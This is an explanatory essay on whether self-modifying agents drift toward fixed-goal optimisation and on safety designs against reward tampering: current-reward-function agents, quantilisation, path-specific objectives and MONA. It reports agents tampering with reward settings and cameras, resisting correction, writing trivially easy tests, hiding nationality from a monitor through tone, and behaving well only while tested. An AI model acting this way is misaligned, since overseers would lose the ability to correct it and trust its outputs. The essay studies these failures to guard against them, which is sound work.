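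## Would an agent made of learned rules turn itself into an optimiser of one goal?

People chose a single score for the Darwin Gödel Machine to raise, but an agent that runs on learned rules may have no such score. Its rules may push it towards different things, without any part of the agent weighing the results. If it could rewrite itself, it might replace its rules with a search for whatever best serves a single goal, which would turn heuristic optimisation into direct optimisation. Or it might keep adding and improving rules indefinitely.

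### The cost of being inconsistent

Omohundro expects a self-improving agent to settle on one utility function, even if its designers left its goals buried in its algorithms. An agent that can foresee the effects of its actions will realise that its later versions will modify themselves too. Those versions can serve its present goals only if the agent works out what those goals are and records them clearly.

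He also argues that inconsistent preferences waste resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will always want to be in another city. If each journey costs $50, it spends $150 to get back to where it began. According to the expected utility theorem, a result from economics, an agent is open to losses like this unless it behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

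Business rivals and natural selection put pressure only on weaknesses that someone is already exploiting. A self-improving agent could look for weaknesses that nobody has found yet, and Omohundro expects it to remove them all if doing so doesn't take too many resources.

In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh accept that an AI system could develop this way, since every step would make it better at achieving its goal. They find much less support for the claim that it very probably would. The theorem shows that others could exploit an inconsistent agent, but the agent may not lose enough to make rebuilding itself worthwhile. People buy extended warranties they don't need, for example, but they rarely lose money to the same trick repeatedly. An agent deciding whether to rebuild itself is not yet a perfect optimiser, so it may tolerate small avoidable losses that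 a perfect optimiser would not.

Rebuilding itself as a maximiser could also be dangerous for the agent. A maximiser will sacrifice anything its utility function leaves out for the smallest gain in what the function includes. An agent that doesn't fully understand its own values might omit one when it writes the function, and its later self would have no reason to put that value back. Armstrong and his co-authors think the case for consistency is strongest where competitors are likely to exploit weaknesses. In a more cooperative setting, agents might agree to be less rational individually for the sake of the group.

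A researcher could measure a language model's consistency by asking it to choose between every two of ten outcomes, which takes 45 questions, and counting how many of the 120 possible sets of three contain a circle like the one between the cities. A model that chose at random would produce about 30 circles. Finding fewer circles in more capable models would fit Omohundro's prediction, but training could have removed them without any self-modification. A model might also answer consistently within each conversation but favour different outcomes in different conversations.

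### An agent that settles for enough

An agent might avoid becoming a maximiser by settling for less than the best. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Armstrong argues that such an agent may not stay content with less. He defines a satisficer as an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a target. For example, if its utility is the number of paperclips it makes and its target is 9, it can stop when it is 90% sure that it has made ten, whereas a maximiser would keep making more.

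Armstrong's argument begins by comparing the two kinds of agent by the same utility function U:

E[U | a maximiser of U exists] ≥ E[U | a satisficer of U exists]

A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility. A satisficer sometimes makes a different one, which cannot be better and may be worse. So whatever plan the satisficer has for reaching its target, it could instead turn itself into a maximiser and let the maximiser carry out the plan. If the plan is complicated and self-modification is easy, this may be the simpler way to succeed. Armstrong allows an exception where other agents penalise maximisers.

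The inequality shows only that the rewrite would be acceptable to the satisficer. If the satisficer's own plan already meets the target, it has no reason to prefer the rewrite. But a commenter on Armstrong's essay supplied a case where the agent has to change. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, appears on a game show. The host tosses a coin, and if she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take a prize of 9 or refuse it and get 10. As a satisficer, she would accept the 9, because it meets her target. Before the toss, her two options are therefore worth:

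stay a satisficer: ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

become a maximiser: ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

Only the second reaches her target, so she rewrites herself. She would not need to do this if she could choose a complete strategy before the toss and stick to it. Armstrong accepts this, but points out that she would then behave like a maximiser anyway.

Another critic proposed capping the utility function itself, so that paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing. Both of Sally's options are then worth 8.5, and she has no reason to change. The cap also makes her less willing to gamble. A one-in-a-million chance of ten million paperclips has an expected value of 10, which would satisfy Armstrong's satisficer, but with the cap it is worth almost nothing. Armstrong replied that an agent with a capped utility function is already a maximiser, and that it might obsessively recount its nine paperclips to make sure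 it has them. By the end, he and his critic agreed about what each design would do and disagreed only about which one to call a "satisficer".

A satisficer that could not edit its own code could still build a separate maximiser, which might keep going after the satisficer had reached its threshold. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* instead describes an agent that tries to make the expected value of some variable equal to a target, so that too much is as bad as too little. If Sally's second prize were 12 paperclips, becoming a maximiser would give her an average of 10, which misses a target of exactly 9. She would do better to take the first prize two times in three.

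Sally already compares her options with a target, so she has an objective from the beginning. Armstrong's argument explains how an agent with a limited objective might start to pursue it without limit, but not how a collection of rules would acquire an objective.

### Where would a fixed goal come from?

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises this problem in *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*. Writers on AI safety often picture an AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that can handle a very wide range of tasks) as a set of abilities inside a "wrapper", an outer process that pursues one unchanging goal and decides which ability to use. In another essay, *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022), nostalgebraist calls these agents "wrapper-minds".

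The wrapper does not explain the system's capability. The goal of making paperclips does not help with choosing a chess move, so a paperclip maximiser that plays chess well must have a separate ability for chess. People have many such abilities, including planning and working out what others are thinking, and they use them for whatever they want at the time. They surpassed the other apes without a fixed goal. Their goals change over the years, and they often welcome the change.

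A perfect optimiser protects its goal because it judges each change by the goal it already has. nostalgebraist accepts this argument, but it applies only to an agent that already has a wrapper, so it cannot explain why an agent without a wrapper would acquire one. The argument from inconsistent preferences does not explain this either, because an agent could have one consistent set of preferences on Monday and a different consistent set on Friday.

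Armstrong and his co-authors also use people as a counterexample to Omohundro's claim that almost any advanced AI system would try to become more rational. Some people avoid becoming more rational, and many turn down high-powered careers. Anyone who expects AI systems to be different must assume either that their motives would be unlike those of many people, or that people would develop the same drives if they became superintelligent. Omohundro's paper offers no real evidence for either assumption.

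Critics of the comparison reply that a person who gives up some rationality for pleasure is not necessarily failing to pursue her goals, because rationality is usually a means to ends such as pleasure. People also face limits that an AI system might not. Their lives are short, learning takes up much of their time, and they cannot rewrite themselves to remove an unwanted desire, such as the desire for status. People therefore show that an agent can be very capable without a fixed goal, but they are weaker evidence about what an agent would do if it could easily give itself one.

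### Alice and the werewolf

Those who expect agents to end up with fixed goals argue that an agent can want a stable goal before it has one. Their example is Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human-Alice and werewolf-Alice want different things, and each keeps undoing the other's work. Both would benefit if Alice had one stable goal, although they disagree about which goal it should be.

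An example with invented numbers shows how they might reach an agreement. Suppose Alice is a werewolf every other day, and her two selves disagree about a lamp. Each day, human-Alice gets 10 units of utility only if the lamp is on, and werewolf-Alice gets 10 only if it is off. Whoever is in charge resets the lamp and loses 2 units by doing so. Over two days, each self gets 10 − 2 = 8.

Now suppose they could dim the lamp, which both find tolerable and value at 7 a day. Each would then get 14 over two days, with no further resetting. Alice could make the arrangement permanent by rewriting herself to maximise the sum of the two utility functions:

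W = U_human + U_werewolf

W is 14 a day with the lamp dimmed and 10 with it fully on or off, so the new Alice leaves it dimmed.

The bargain works only if each self cares about what happens while the other is in charge. If human-Alice cares only about her own days, she refuses, because she gets 8 on each of them by fighting and only 7 with the dimmed lamp.

Each self must also be unable to back out, because once they have dimmed the lamp, whoever is in charge can turn it to her preferred setting and get 8 that day instead of 7. They could ensure this with a rewrite that neither self can reverse, whereas a promise might not last past the first change of shape.

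The selves must also have roughly equal power. If human-Alice could lock the werewolf up, she would get 20 over two days, minus whatever she gave up to get the lock. She would choose this over the bargain if she gave up less than 6. Alice would still end up with a single goal, but it would be human-Alice's goal and not a compromise.

Finally, adding the two functions requires a common scale. Multiplying all the werewolf's numbers by three would not change its preferences, but W would then be 30 with the lamp off and 28 with it dimmed, so the new Alice would turn it off. Walasek and Brown (2023) argue that people have no universal scale of value, and can compare options only by using particular values that depend on their goals or current state. If so, they say, an individual's choices are severely limited in how rational they can be by Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining several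 rankings into one can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. The same problem could arise for an agent whose drives ranked outcomes but had no common unit.

Both of Alice's selves could see that the dimmed lamp is better than fighting, even without a common scale. But they could settle that dispute with a simple rule, such as "leave the lamp dimmed". They would need a shared utility function only if they expected many choices that no existing rule covered.

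### Who directs the making of new rules?

*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* also centres its case on unfamiliar choices. If an agent trains in a sufficiently varied world, no fixed set of rules that fits in its memory will cover everything it meets, so it will need a way to make new rules as it goes. For example, a warehouse robot that finds the floor flooded for the first time could make a rule to wait, to drive through slowly or to take the parcels round by the road. It needs some standard for choosing between these rules.

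According to the essay, training would make that standard resemble the training objective, because new rules that served anything else would earn less reward. The machinery for making rules would also need to be able to suppress old rules that stopped working. Shortages would strengthen the effect, because an agent that often had barely enough resources to succeed would fail whenever it spent some of them on another goal, and training would gradually remove such goals.

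The essay's critics agree that a capable agent needs to make new rules but doubt that this requires one master goal. The rule-making machinery could be a tool that existing rules call on. The robot might have learned to stop and think whenever it sees something strange. It would use the machinery to find a way past the water, store the new rule and return to its rounds. Next week a different habit might lead it to use the same machinery to save battery power. People seem to use their planning ability this way.

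Critics also doubt that training could keep the machinery directed at its objective. Training gives feedback only on what the agent does. A boat that circles for points, like the one in CoastRunners, seldom reaches the finish line, so a reward for finishing is unlikely to change its behaviour. An agent that made its own rules might also influence its training through the actions it takes.

The defence includes some large concessions. The machinery would probably aim at a proxy for the training objective, the process might stop halfway, as it did with people, and the resulting structure could be more complicated than a wrapper. In this account, the tendency also comes from training rather than from intelligence as such, so the argument is mostly about how an outside process might produce an optimiser. For it to support the idea that an agent would turn itself into one, the rule-making machinery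 would have to go on to rewrite the rest of the agent.

### Values that depend on the situation

Shard theory gives a more detailed account of an agent without a wrapper. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises the theory, in which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner describe human values as "shards". Shards are influences on decisions that become active in particular situations, and rewards create them. When a man tells a joke and his friend smiles, for example, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as deciding to see the friend. After many such moments, he has a friendship shard that affects his choices when friends are around or on his mind.

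*Shard theory is it true for humans* recounts Pope and Turner's example of a baby who likes juice. The baby learns to grab a juice pouch, then to move around to find one, and later to keep track of where one might be. Each step helps the baby get juice, but none requires a general plan for maximising it. Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement too, so shard theory might apply to those systems.

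An agent with values like this may have little reason to strike Alice's bargain, because each value influences decisions only in its own situations, like the version of human-Alice who cares only about her own days. The agent could still notice a conflict when two values were active at once, but it might settle it without rewriting everything else.

An agent like this might also extend its values to a new area without giving up the old ones. For example, a woman with ordinary moral habits, such as not stealing and being kind, has to decide which charity to support. Her habits don't cover this choice, so she adopts the principle of doing the most good for the most people. Later she realises that the principle would sometimes require her to steal. She can restrict it to charitable giving, revise it so that it respects her older values, or drop it. In each case, her existing values stop the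 new principle from taking over.

The main difficulty is that some shards may be better at planning than others. A man's ambition might lead him to take a job abroad and fill his evenings with work, until he is rarely in situations that remind him of his friends. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* contains the objection that a shard more capable of pursuing goals would eventually take control. But it also notes that one well-known summary lists this among the theory's own claims. If that summary is right, shard theory describes how an agent's values begin and leaves open whether one of them will later take over. A takeover would be easier in an agent that could rewrite itself, because the values active while it planned the rewrite could shape the result.

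### How goals change without a decision

The debate so far has treated a change of goal as something an agent decides on. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) describes four ways in which an agent's effective goals, the ones that actually guide its behaviour, can change. Two of them can happen through ordinary learning, without any decision by the agent.

| Kind of change | Example | Deliberate? |
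|---|---|---|
| Motivation drift: the agent comes to value something new | A person learns to like mushrooms | No |
| Representation drift: the agent interprets an existing goal differently | Someone who protects pets decides that cows count as pets | No |
| Motivation hacking: the agent edits what it finds rewarding | A person accepts an implant that causes constant bliss | Yes |
| Representation hacking: the agent changes its picture of the world so that its goals seem fulfilled | An agent that values rabbits simulates them instead of caring for real ones | Yes |

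Motivation drift tends to give an agent more goals. Things that predict reward become rewarding themselves. This is how people come to want money, and some keep pursuing it long after they have enough. Omohundro expects agents to clarify their values into a single function, but each time an agent did this, ordinary learning could add a new goal.

Designers could prevent motivation drift by fixing the agent's goal in its program and having it predict how well each action would serve that goal. This would make representation drift more serious. An agent told to make people happy might start by doing so in conventional ways, then conclude as it learned more that forcing heroin on them would achieve its goal better. Its written goal would not have changed, and it would have no other values to restrain it.

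Herd and colleagues think that human motivation avoids some of this danger because it drifts. A Christian who helps the poor to obey God may lose his faith and go on helping them, because he has come to value helping for its own sake. Having many separate values can keep behaviour steady when one belief changes. But an agent with such a system might be more open to motivation hacking. If it has learned that new sources of pleasure are usually good, it could find the idea of the implant attractive even by its present values.

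An agent is less likely to accept the implant if it judges the predicted results by its current goals, as the realistic chess agent does. Herd and colleagues doubt that it would be practical for an agent to do this for every thought. They suggest a hybrid agent that uses learned habits to choose what to think about and makes full predictions only before it acts.

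## How do the distinctions change the design and safety analysis of an agent?

Herd and colleagues describe an agent that judges actions by its current goals. A more exact version of this idea in reinforcement learning removes the agent's reason to rewrite its own objective. Other designs limit how far an agent's search can move from familiar behaviour, or stop it from benefiting from effects that nobody wanted it to pursue. Each design depends on assumptions about how the agent optimises, so a designer has to know what kind of agent she has before choosing a design.

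### Scoring the future with today's reward function

An agent tampers with its reward when it influences the process that computes the reward instead of doing the task. The boat in CoastRunners did not do this, because it exploited a badly written reward without altering the scoring program. Everitt and colleagues illustrate tampering with a grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step it receives

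reward = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so θ_diamond should be +1 and θ_rock should be −1. By mistake, the two settings start reversed. If the agent walks over the user's square, both settings change to their intended values. The agent can also flip either setting by stepping on a special square. A standard reinforcement learner that has found the best policy sets both to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

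The proposed remedy is current-reward-function optimisation, an idea that goes back to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. At time k, the agent predicts where each plan would lead and scores the whole future with the settings in force now:

standard agent: maximise Σ R(sₜ; θₜ)

current-reward-function agent: maximise Σ R(sₜ; θₖ)

Here sₜ and θₜ are the state of the world and the settings at a later time t. Flipping a setting changes θₜ but not θₖ, so the agent gains nothing from it directly. The change can still matter indirectly, because the later settings determine the agent's later actions. Designers can build the agent to take this indirect effect into account or to ignore it.

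Suppose the agent could fill the goal area with two rocks, worth 2 points a step by its present settings. If it visits the user first, its settings will change and it will collect a diamond instead, which its present settings score at −1. An agent that considers future changes walks round the user and gathers rocks. An agent that ignores them plans as if it would go on collecting rocks even if its settings changed, so it has no reason to avoid the user. It walks over the user's square, its settings change, and it gathers diamonds from then on.

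| Agent | The user's square | The settings | What it collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learner | No reason to accept a correction that lowers its reward | Sets both to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Considers future changes | Avoids it | Leaves them alone | Rocks |
| Ignores future changes | Does not avoid it | Leaves them alone | Diamonds |

So the agent that considers future changes resists correction, like the realistic chess agent. The other agent accepts correction because, like the ignorant chess agent, it doesn't foresee how a change will affect its behaviour. It would be just as indifferent to an accident that reversed its settings. According to Everitt and colleagues, the choice between these agents depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting users change it.

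An agent could also treat the user's corrections as evidence about what she wants. It would visit her as soon as possible, since knowing her wishes helps it satisfy them. But it might interrogate her by force, or disregard a correction that it wrongly judged uninformative. Designers could make such an agent ignore the effects of future changes to its learning process, so that it would not try to stop users from replacing that process.

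Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, trained agents in a similar grid world. This time the reward was correct at the start, but the agent could push a word to make rocks count instead of diamonds, and there were more rocks. A standard agent soon learned to move the word, but a current-reward-function agent did not. The second agent earned less reward but did much better at collecting diamonds. It learned separate value estimates for diamonds and rocks and used whichever matched the current rule, so it would switch to rocks if it pushed the word by accident.

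The method requires an agent that can work out the reward it would get in imagined situations. Everitt and colleagues think that designers could adapt most model-based agents fairly easily, but that model-free ones may be harder to adapt. The reward function must also have no use other than computing the agent's reward. If people can read it, for example, the agent might change it to win their trust, as the paperclip maker did with its programmers.

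Another weakness is that the method protects the rule that computes the reward but not the information the rule receives. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen, an AI safety researcher, imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent might learn to maximise the number the camera reads, which it could do by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the lens.

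In the grid-world version, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds to its camera. Everitt and colleagues build on Hibbard's proposal and suggest rewarding the agent according to where it believes the diamonds are, instead of what its camera shows. An agent that has covered its own lens can still know where the real diamonds are. However, if the reward function misinterprets the agent's beliefs, the agent may find beliefs that score well without any diamonds.

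All these designs assume that the agent optimises the reward function its designers give it. Everitt and colleagues note that they deal only with outer alignment. If training has produced a mesa-optimiser that plans towards a different objective, a better rule for scoring the future may not change what it does. The method also doesn't help if the reward function was wrong to begin with and nobody corrects it.

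### Choosing from the best 1%

An agent that does not change its objective can still do harm if the objective omits something and the agent searches hard for ways to achieve it. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed "quantilisation" as an alternative to always taking the best option. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantiliser starts with a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as those a person would be likely to take. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

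Suppose a delivery firm has a list of 10,000 plans that its couriers would be equally likely to choose for a day's round. A robot with q = 0.01 ranks them by speed and picks one of the fastest 100 at random. It can gain speed, but it only uses plans that a courier might have chosen.

Taylor's guarantee follows from a limit on how often the robot can choose any particular plan. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, defines the quantiliser's probabilities as follows, where D(a) is the probability of action a under the trusted distribution:

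Q(a) = D(a) / q for actions above the cut-off, and 0 for actions below it

An action exactly at the cut-off gets whatever probability remains, which is never more than D(a) / q. Let c(a) be the harm that action a does but the objective leaves out, and assume that c(a) is never negative. Then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a) / q) c(a) = E_D[c] / q

The expected cost of using the quantiliser is therefore at most 1/q times that of using the trusted distribution, or 100 times when q = 0.01.

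Suppose one of the 10,000 plans goes through a street market and causes £100,000 of damage, while the others do no harm. A courier's expected cost is £100,000 / 10,000 = £10. If the market plan is among the fastest 100, the robot chooses it one time in a hundred, so its expected cost is £1,000, which is exactly the limit. If the market plan is the fastest, a robot that maximised speed would choose it every time and cause £100,000 of damage. Taylor also proved that quantilisation is optimal among strategies with the same limit on cost.

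Returning the best of 16 answers from a language model has a similar effect, because it makes any given answer at most 16 times as likely as it would be if the model answered only once.

Quantilisation's guarantee depends on the assumption that hidden effects are only ever harmful. If half of the couriers' plans do £1,000 of unnoticed harm and the other half bring £1,000 of unnoticed benefit, the average cost is zero. A bound of 100 times that average is also zero, but the fastest 1% of plans could all be harmful. Carey proves that quantilisation has no guarantee if hidden effects can be good or bad without limit. In that case, the only safe option is to imitate the trusted distribution exactly.

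Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In a pinball game, for example, a player could keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. On all three tasks, quantilisers did better by the designer's true standard than agents that maximised the misleading reward. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 also clearly beat simply imitating the human players at controlling a hopping robot, but on the other two tasks the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those was pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied.

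These quantilisers learned by copying the best human attempts, so they were amortised and did not compare plans when they acted. The results are therefore little evidence of whether quantilisation would restrain a strong planner. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a related limit for agents that have a wrong reward signal in some states and choose at random among highly rewarded states instead of seeking the highest-rewarded one. That limit can be weak if the agent can spend little of its time in highly rewarded states.

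Quantilisation reduces performance because the robot usually gives up the best plan. A smaller q recovers some of that performance but increases the risk, and *Embedded Agency* points out that designers have no obvious way to choose a safe value. Choosing one is harder still when the robot makes repeated choices. If it picks separately from the top 1% on three occasions, a harmful sequence can become a million (100³) times as likely as it would be with a courier. Choosing one complete plan for the day avoids this multiplication, but the firm then needs a trusted distribution of complete plans.

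According to *Embedded Agency*, a quantiliser also has no special reason to preserve quantilisation when it rewrites itself or builds another agent, so the result might be a maximiser. MIRI's partial answer is that few people would respond to an ordinary task by building a maximiser, so the trusted distribution gives that action a very low probability. If a courier would do it once in a billion choices, the robot would do it at most once in ten million. This protection depends on how good the trusted distribution is, and it weakens with every choice the robot makes.

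### Ignoring gains that come by the wrong route

Quantilisation limits strange plans of every kind. If designers already know which effect worries them, they can change the objective so that the agent gains nothing by causing it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, suggest this for "delicate" parts of the world, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are an example. In the causal influence diagram for the recommender, her beliefs lie on a path from the choice of posts to the number of clicks. The agent's new objective leaves that path out:

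score of a = E[U | the agent does a, but the delicate part is as it would be after a default action]

In their example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. A short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river to clear the path and gets 10 points. The modified agent scores every plan as if the person were still on the path, so the short path earns nothing and it takes the long way.

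The agent still responds to what happens around it. In a version that acted at random 10% of the time, it sometimes knocked the man into the water by mistake. It then took the short path, and earned 1.43 points on average. This flexibility is useful, but the agent does not help the man out of the water. Its objective stops it from using his position as a means to its end, but does not give it any concern for him.

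Current-reward-function optimisation is a special case of this method. The reward function is the delicate part, and the agent evaluates plans as if that function would not change. The same idea covers the proposal to reward a recommender for clicks predicted from a fixed model of the user.

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had used, treating users' interests as delicate. Users' interests drifted less than under ordinary selection when the selection procedure scored each recommender as if those interests had developed without its influence. Accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer. Some drift remained because the simulation is designed to produce it even when recommendations are random.

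Removing an incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it much, and stability is hard to prove.

The designers also need a causal model accurate enough to predict how the delicate part would have developed otherwise. Experiments alone generally cannot show this for effects that unfold over several steps, so designers must rely on a simulator, further assumptions or a rough substitute, such as holding the delicate part at its current value. They must also identify the delicate part in advance, which they cannot do for an aim they have not thought of.

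### Rewarding plans that look good in advance

Google DeepMind's MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", does not require designers to predict which harmful plan an agent might find. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, aim it at "multi-step reward hacking", in which an agent collects undeserved reward through a plan whose steps only pay off together. An ordinary reinforcement learner adjusts each action to increase all the reward that follows it. MONA adjusts each action only to increase the reward for that step, plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later:

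ordinary training: rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

MONA: rᵢ + approvalᵢ

In MONA, the overseer approves an action before seeing its results. Ordinary training reinforces an early action that secretly makes a later reward easier to get, but MONA reinforces it only if the overseer can see why it is a good idea. In a causal influence diagram, an agent choosing action i under MONA has no incentive to control any later state or reward.

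The researchers compared the two methods on three tasks, using the same rewards for both.

In one experiment, a version of the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, but nobody checked whether the tests were thorough. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass, so it scored well on its own tests and badly on a separate, high-quality set. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. The set-up was somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it would have room to improve.

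In another task, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to lend using only the rewritten text. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrite. It described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally and an identical English applicant's with more doubt, then based its decision on that tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent's performance did not change, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

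The monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but this penalty may not have taught the ordinary agent to hide it. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions, and the agent still used the disguise. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training began.

The last task was a grid world where an agent had to push a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera could push in two boxes and collect twice the reward. Here the researchers varied how many future steps were taken into account in training. Agents trained with a short horizon pushed in one box, as intended, while those trained with a longer horizon blocked the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but they could still find a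 horizon that was long enough for the task and short enough to avoid the hack.

The protection disappears if approval depends on results. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from the rewritten text. The agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summary, and the hack returned. Krueger and colleagues' experiments suggest that choosing among trained agents poses a similar danger. If developers train many agents with MONA and keep those with the best long-term results, they could select for the long-term plans that MONA was supposed to exclude.

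The drawback of MONA is that the agent cannot easily learn plans that are good for reasons its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that baffled experts during a match and turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably not have found it. In 2025, they recommended MONA for the systems of the time only where developers could not tolerate even rare disguised failures.

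MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the agent could have written code that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. The agent could also mislead the overseer into approving a bad action. MONA would not necessarily remove any long-term goals a model brings from its earlier training, or any planning process it learns on its own.

### Eight cases for one delivery robot

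The three distinctions combine into eight cases, which call for different safety checks. The robot in this table and its failures are invented. Its makers want it to take parcels to the right people quickly and safely, and they measure success by how soon each parcel is scanned at its destination.

| Optimisation | How it arises in the robot | Likeliest failure | Evidence most likely to reveal it |
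|---|---|---|---|
| Intended, direct, initial | The makers wrote a planner that minimises delivery time | It cuts through a playground because the objective gives no cost to frightening children | Specification review: look for what the objective leaves out |
| Intended, heuristic, initial | The robot learned driving habits from good couriers | It mounts the kerb when snow hides the road markings | Tests under changed conditions |
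| Incidental, direct, initial | In training, its network learned to plan towards scans instead of deliveries | It scans a parcel and drives off with it when that is quicker | Inspection of internals, with tests that separate scanning from delivering |
| Incidental, heuristic, initial | It learned to take parcels to the nearest door, because every house in training had only one | It leaves parcels in the lobbies of blocks of flats | Tests under changed conditions |
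| Intended, direct, self-modifying | The makers let it replace its habits with a planner that it writes itself | The planner omits a precaution that only the old habits contained, such as slowing down near schools | Checks after each self-change, including a new specification review |
| Intended, heuristic, self-modifying | The makers let it edit its own driving rules | Small errors build up over many edits | Checks after each self-change, using test journeys it has not seen |
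| Incidental, direct, self-modifying | To save computation, it rewrites its planner to aim at scans | It pursues scans competently and resists later correction | Checks after each self-change, including inspection of internals by software it cannot edit |
| Incidental, heuristic, self-modifying | While tidying its code, it stops recording near misses, and the makers keep the version with the cleanest record | Dangerous habits spread unnoticed | Checks after each self-change against records it cannot edit, such as street cameras |

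Reviewing the specification works best for the planner the makers wrote, because the robot uses the objective they review. With a learned network, they could approve the whole training objective and still not know what the robot was aiming at.

Testing under changed conditions can distinguish two of the robots with unintended objectives. If the makers put a working scanner at the depot gate, the robot that plans towards scans could scan every parcel there and stop, while the robot with the nearest-door habit would carry on to the houses. But a planner might work out that it was being tested and behave well until the test was over, which is why the table adds inspection of its internals. Inspection can currently find plans in small networks such as the Sokoban agent, but it is much less reliable at identifying a network's ultimate objective.

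The design responses apply to different parts of the table. The makers could turn their own planner into a quantiliser by changing how it selects a route, but they could not do this to a planner hidden inside a network, because they have no access to its list of options. Path-specific objectives can remove the robot's gain from an effect the makers have already identified, such as influencing a scanner. MONA would suit a robot that learned to exploit scans over several steps, if the early steps looked useless or suspicious to the overseer. If the robot can rewrite its planner, current-reward-function optimisation removes its direct gain from changing the objective, but the makers still have to decide whether it should foresee and resist their corrections.

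If a robot can modify itself, its makers have to review it repeatedly. A review of the first version is not reliable evidence about the tenth if the robot has rewritten the part that was reviewed. Each review also has to compare the new version with the original, not just with the previous one, because a series of acceptable small changes can add up to a large one.

### Where the cases blur

One robot can fit several cases at once. It might choose streets with a planner its makers wrote, steer by learned habits, and have picked up an unintended preference for the nearest door. A designer should therefore classify each important part of the robot's behaviour rather than the robot as a whole.

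The makers' intentions may have been too vague to settle whether an objective was intended. They wanted the robot to save time, but may never have considered whether it should do so by refusing to stop for a lost child. Their intentions can also change. If they discover the nearest-door habit and keep it because customers like it, the robot's objective becomes intended even though its behaviour stays the same.

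A bad habit is sometimes hard to distinguish from an unintended objective. The robot that mounts the kerb in the snow has lost some of its ability to drive, while the one in the lobby drives well but goes to the wrong place. A robot that takes a parcel to the wrong door in heavy snow could have either problem. To find out which, the makers would need further tests, such as blocking the robot's path to the nearest door to see whether it looks for another route there.

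Like AlphaZero, the robot's planner might be partly heuristic, using learned estimates to decide which routes to consider. If the makers change its objective from speed to quietness, it may start comparing routes by noise straight away but still consider only fast main roads. The makers couldn't detect this problem by reading the new objective, so they would have to test whether the robot finds quiet streets that were never useful before.

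Self-modification is clearest when the robot edits its own program, but the robot can also influence what its successor learns if it chooses which journeys engineers at the factory use to train the next version. If it sends only journeys with quick scans, the next version may give more weight to scans, whether or not the robot was trying to cause this. Checks that begin only when the robot edits its code would miss this influence, so the makers also need to compare the journeys it sends with those it leaves out.
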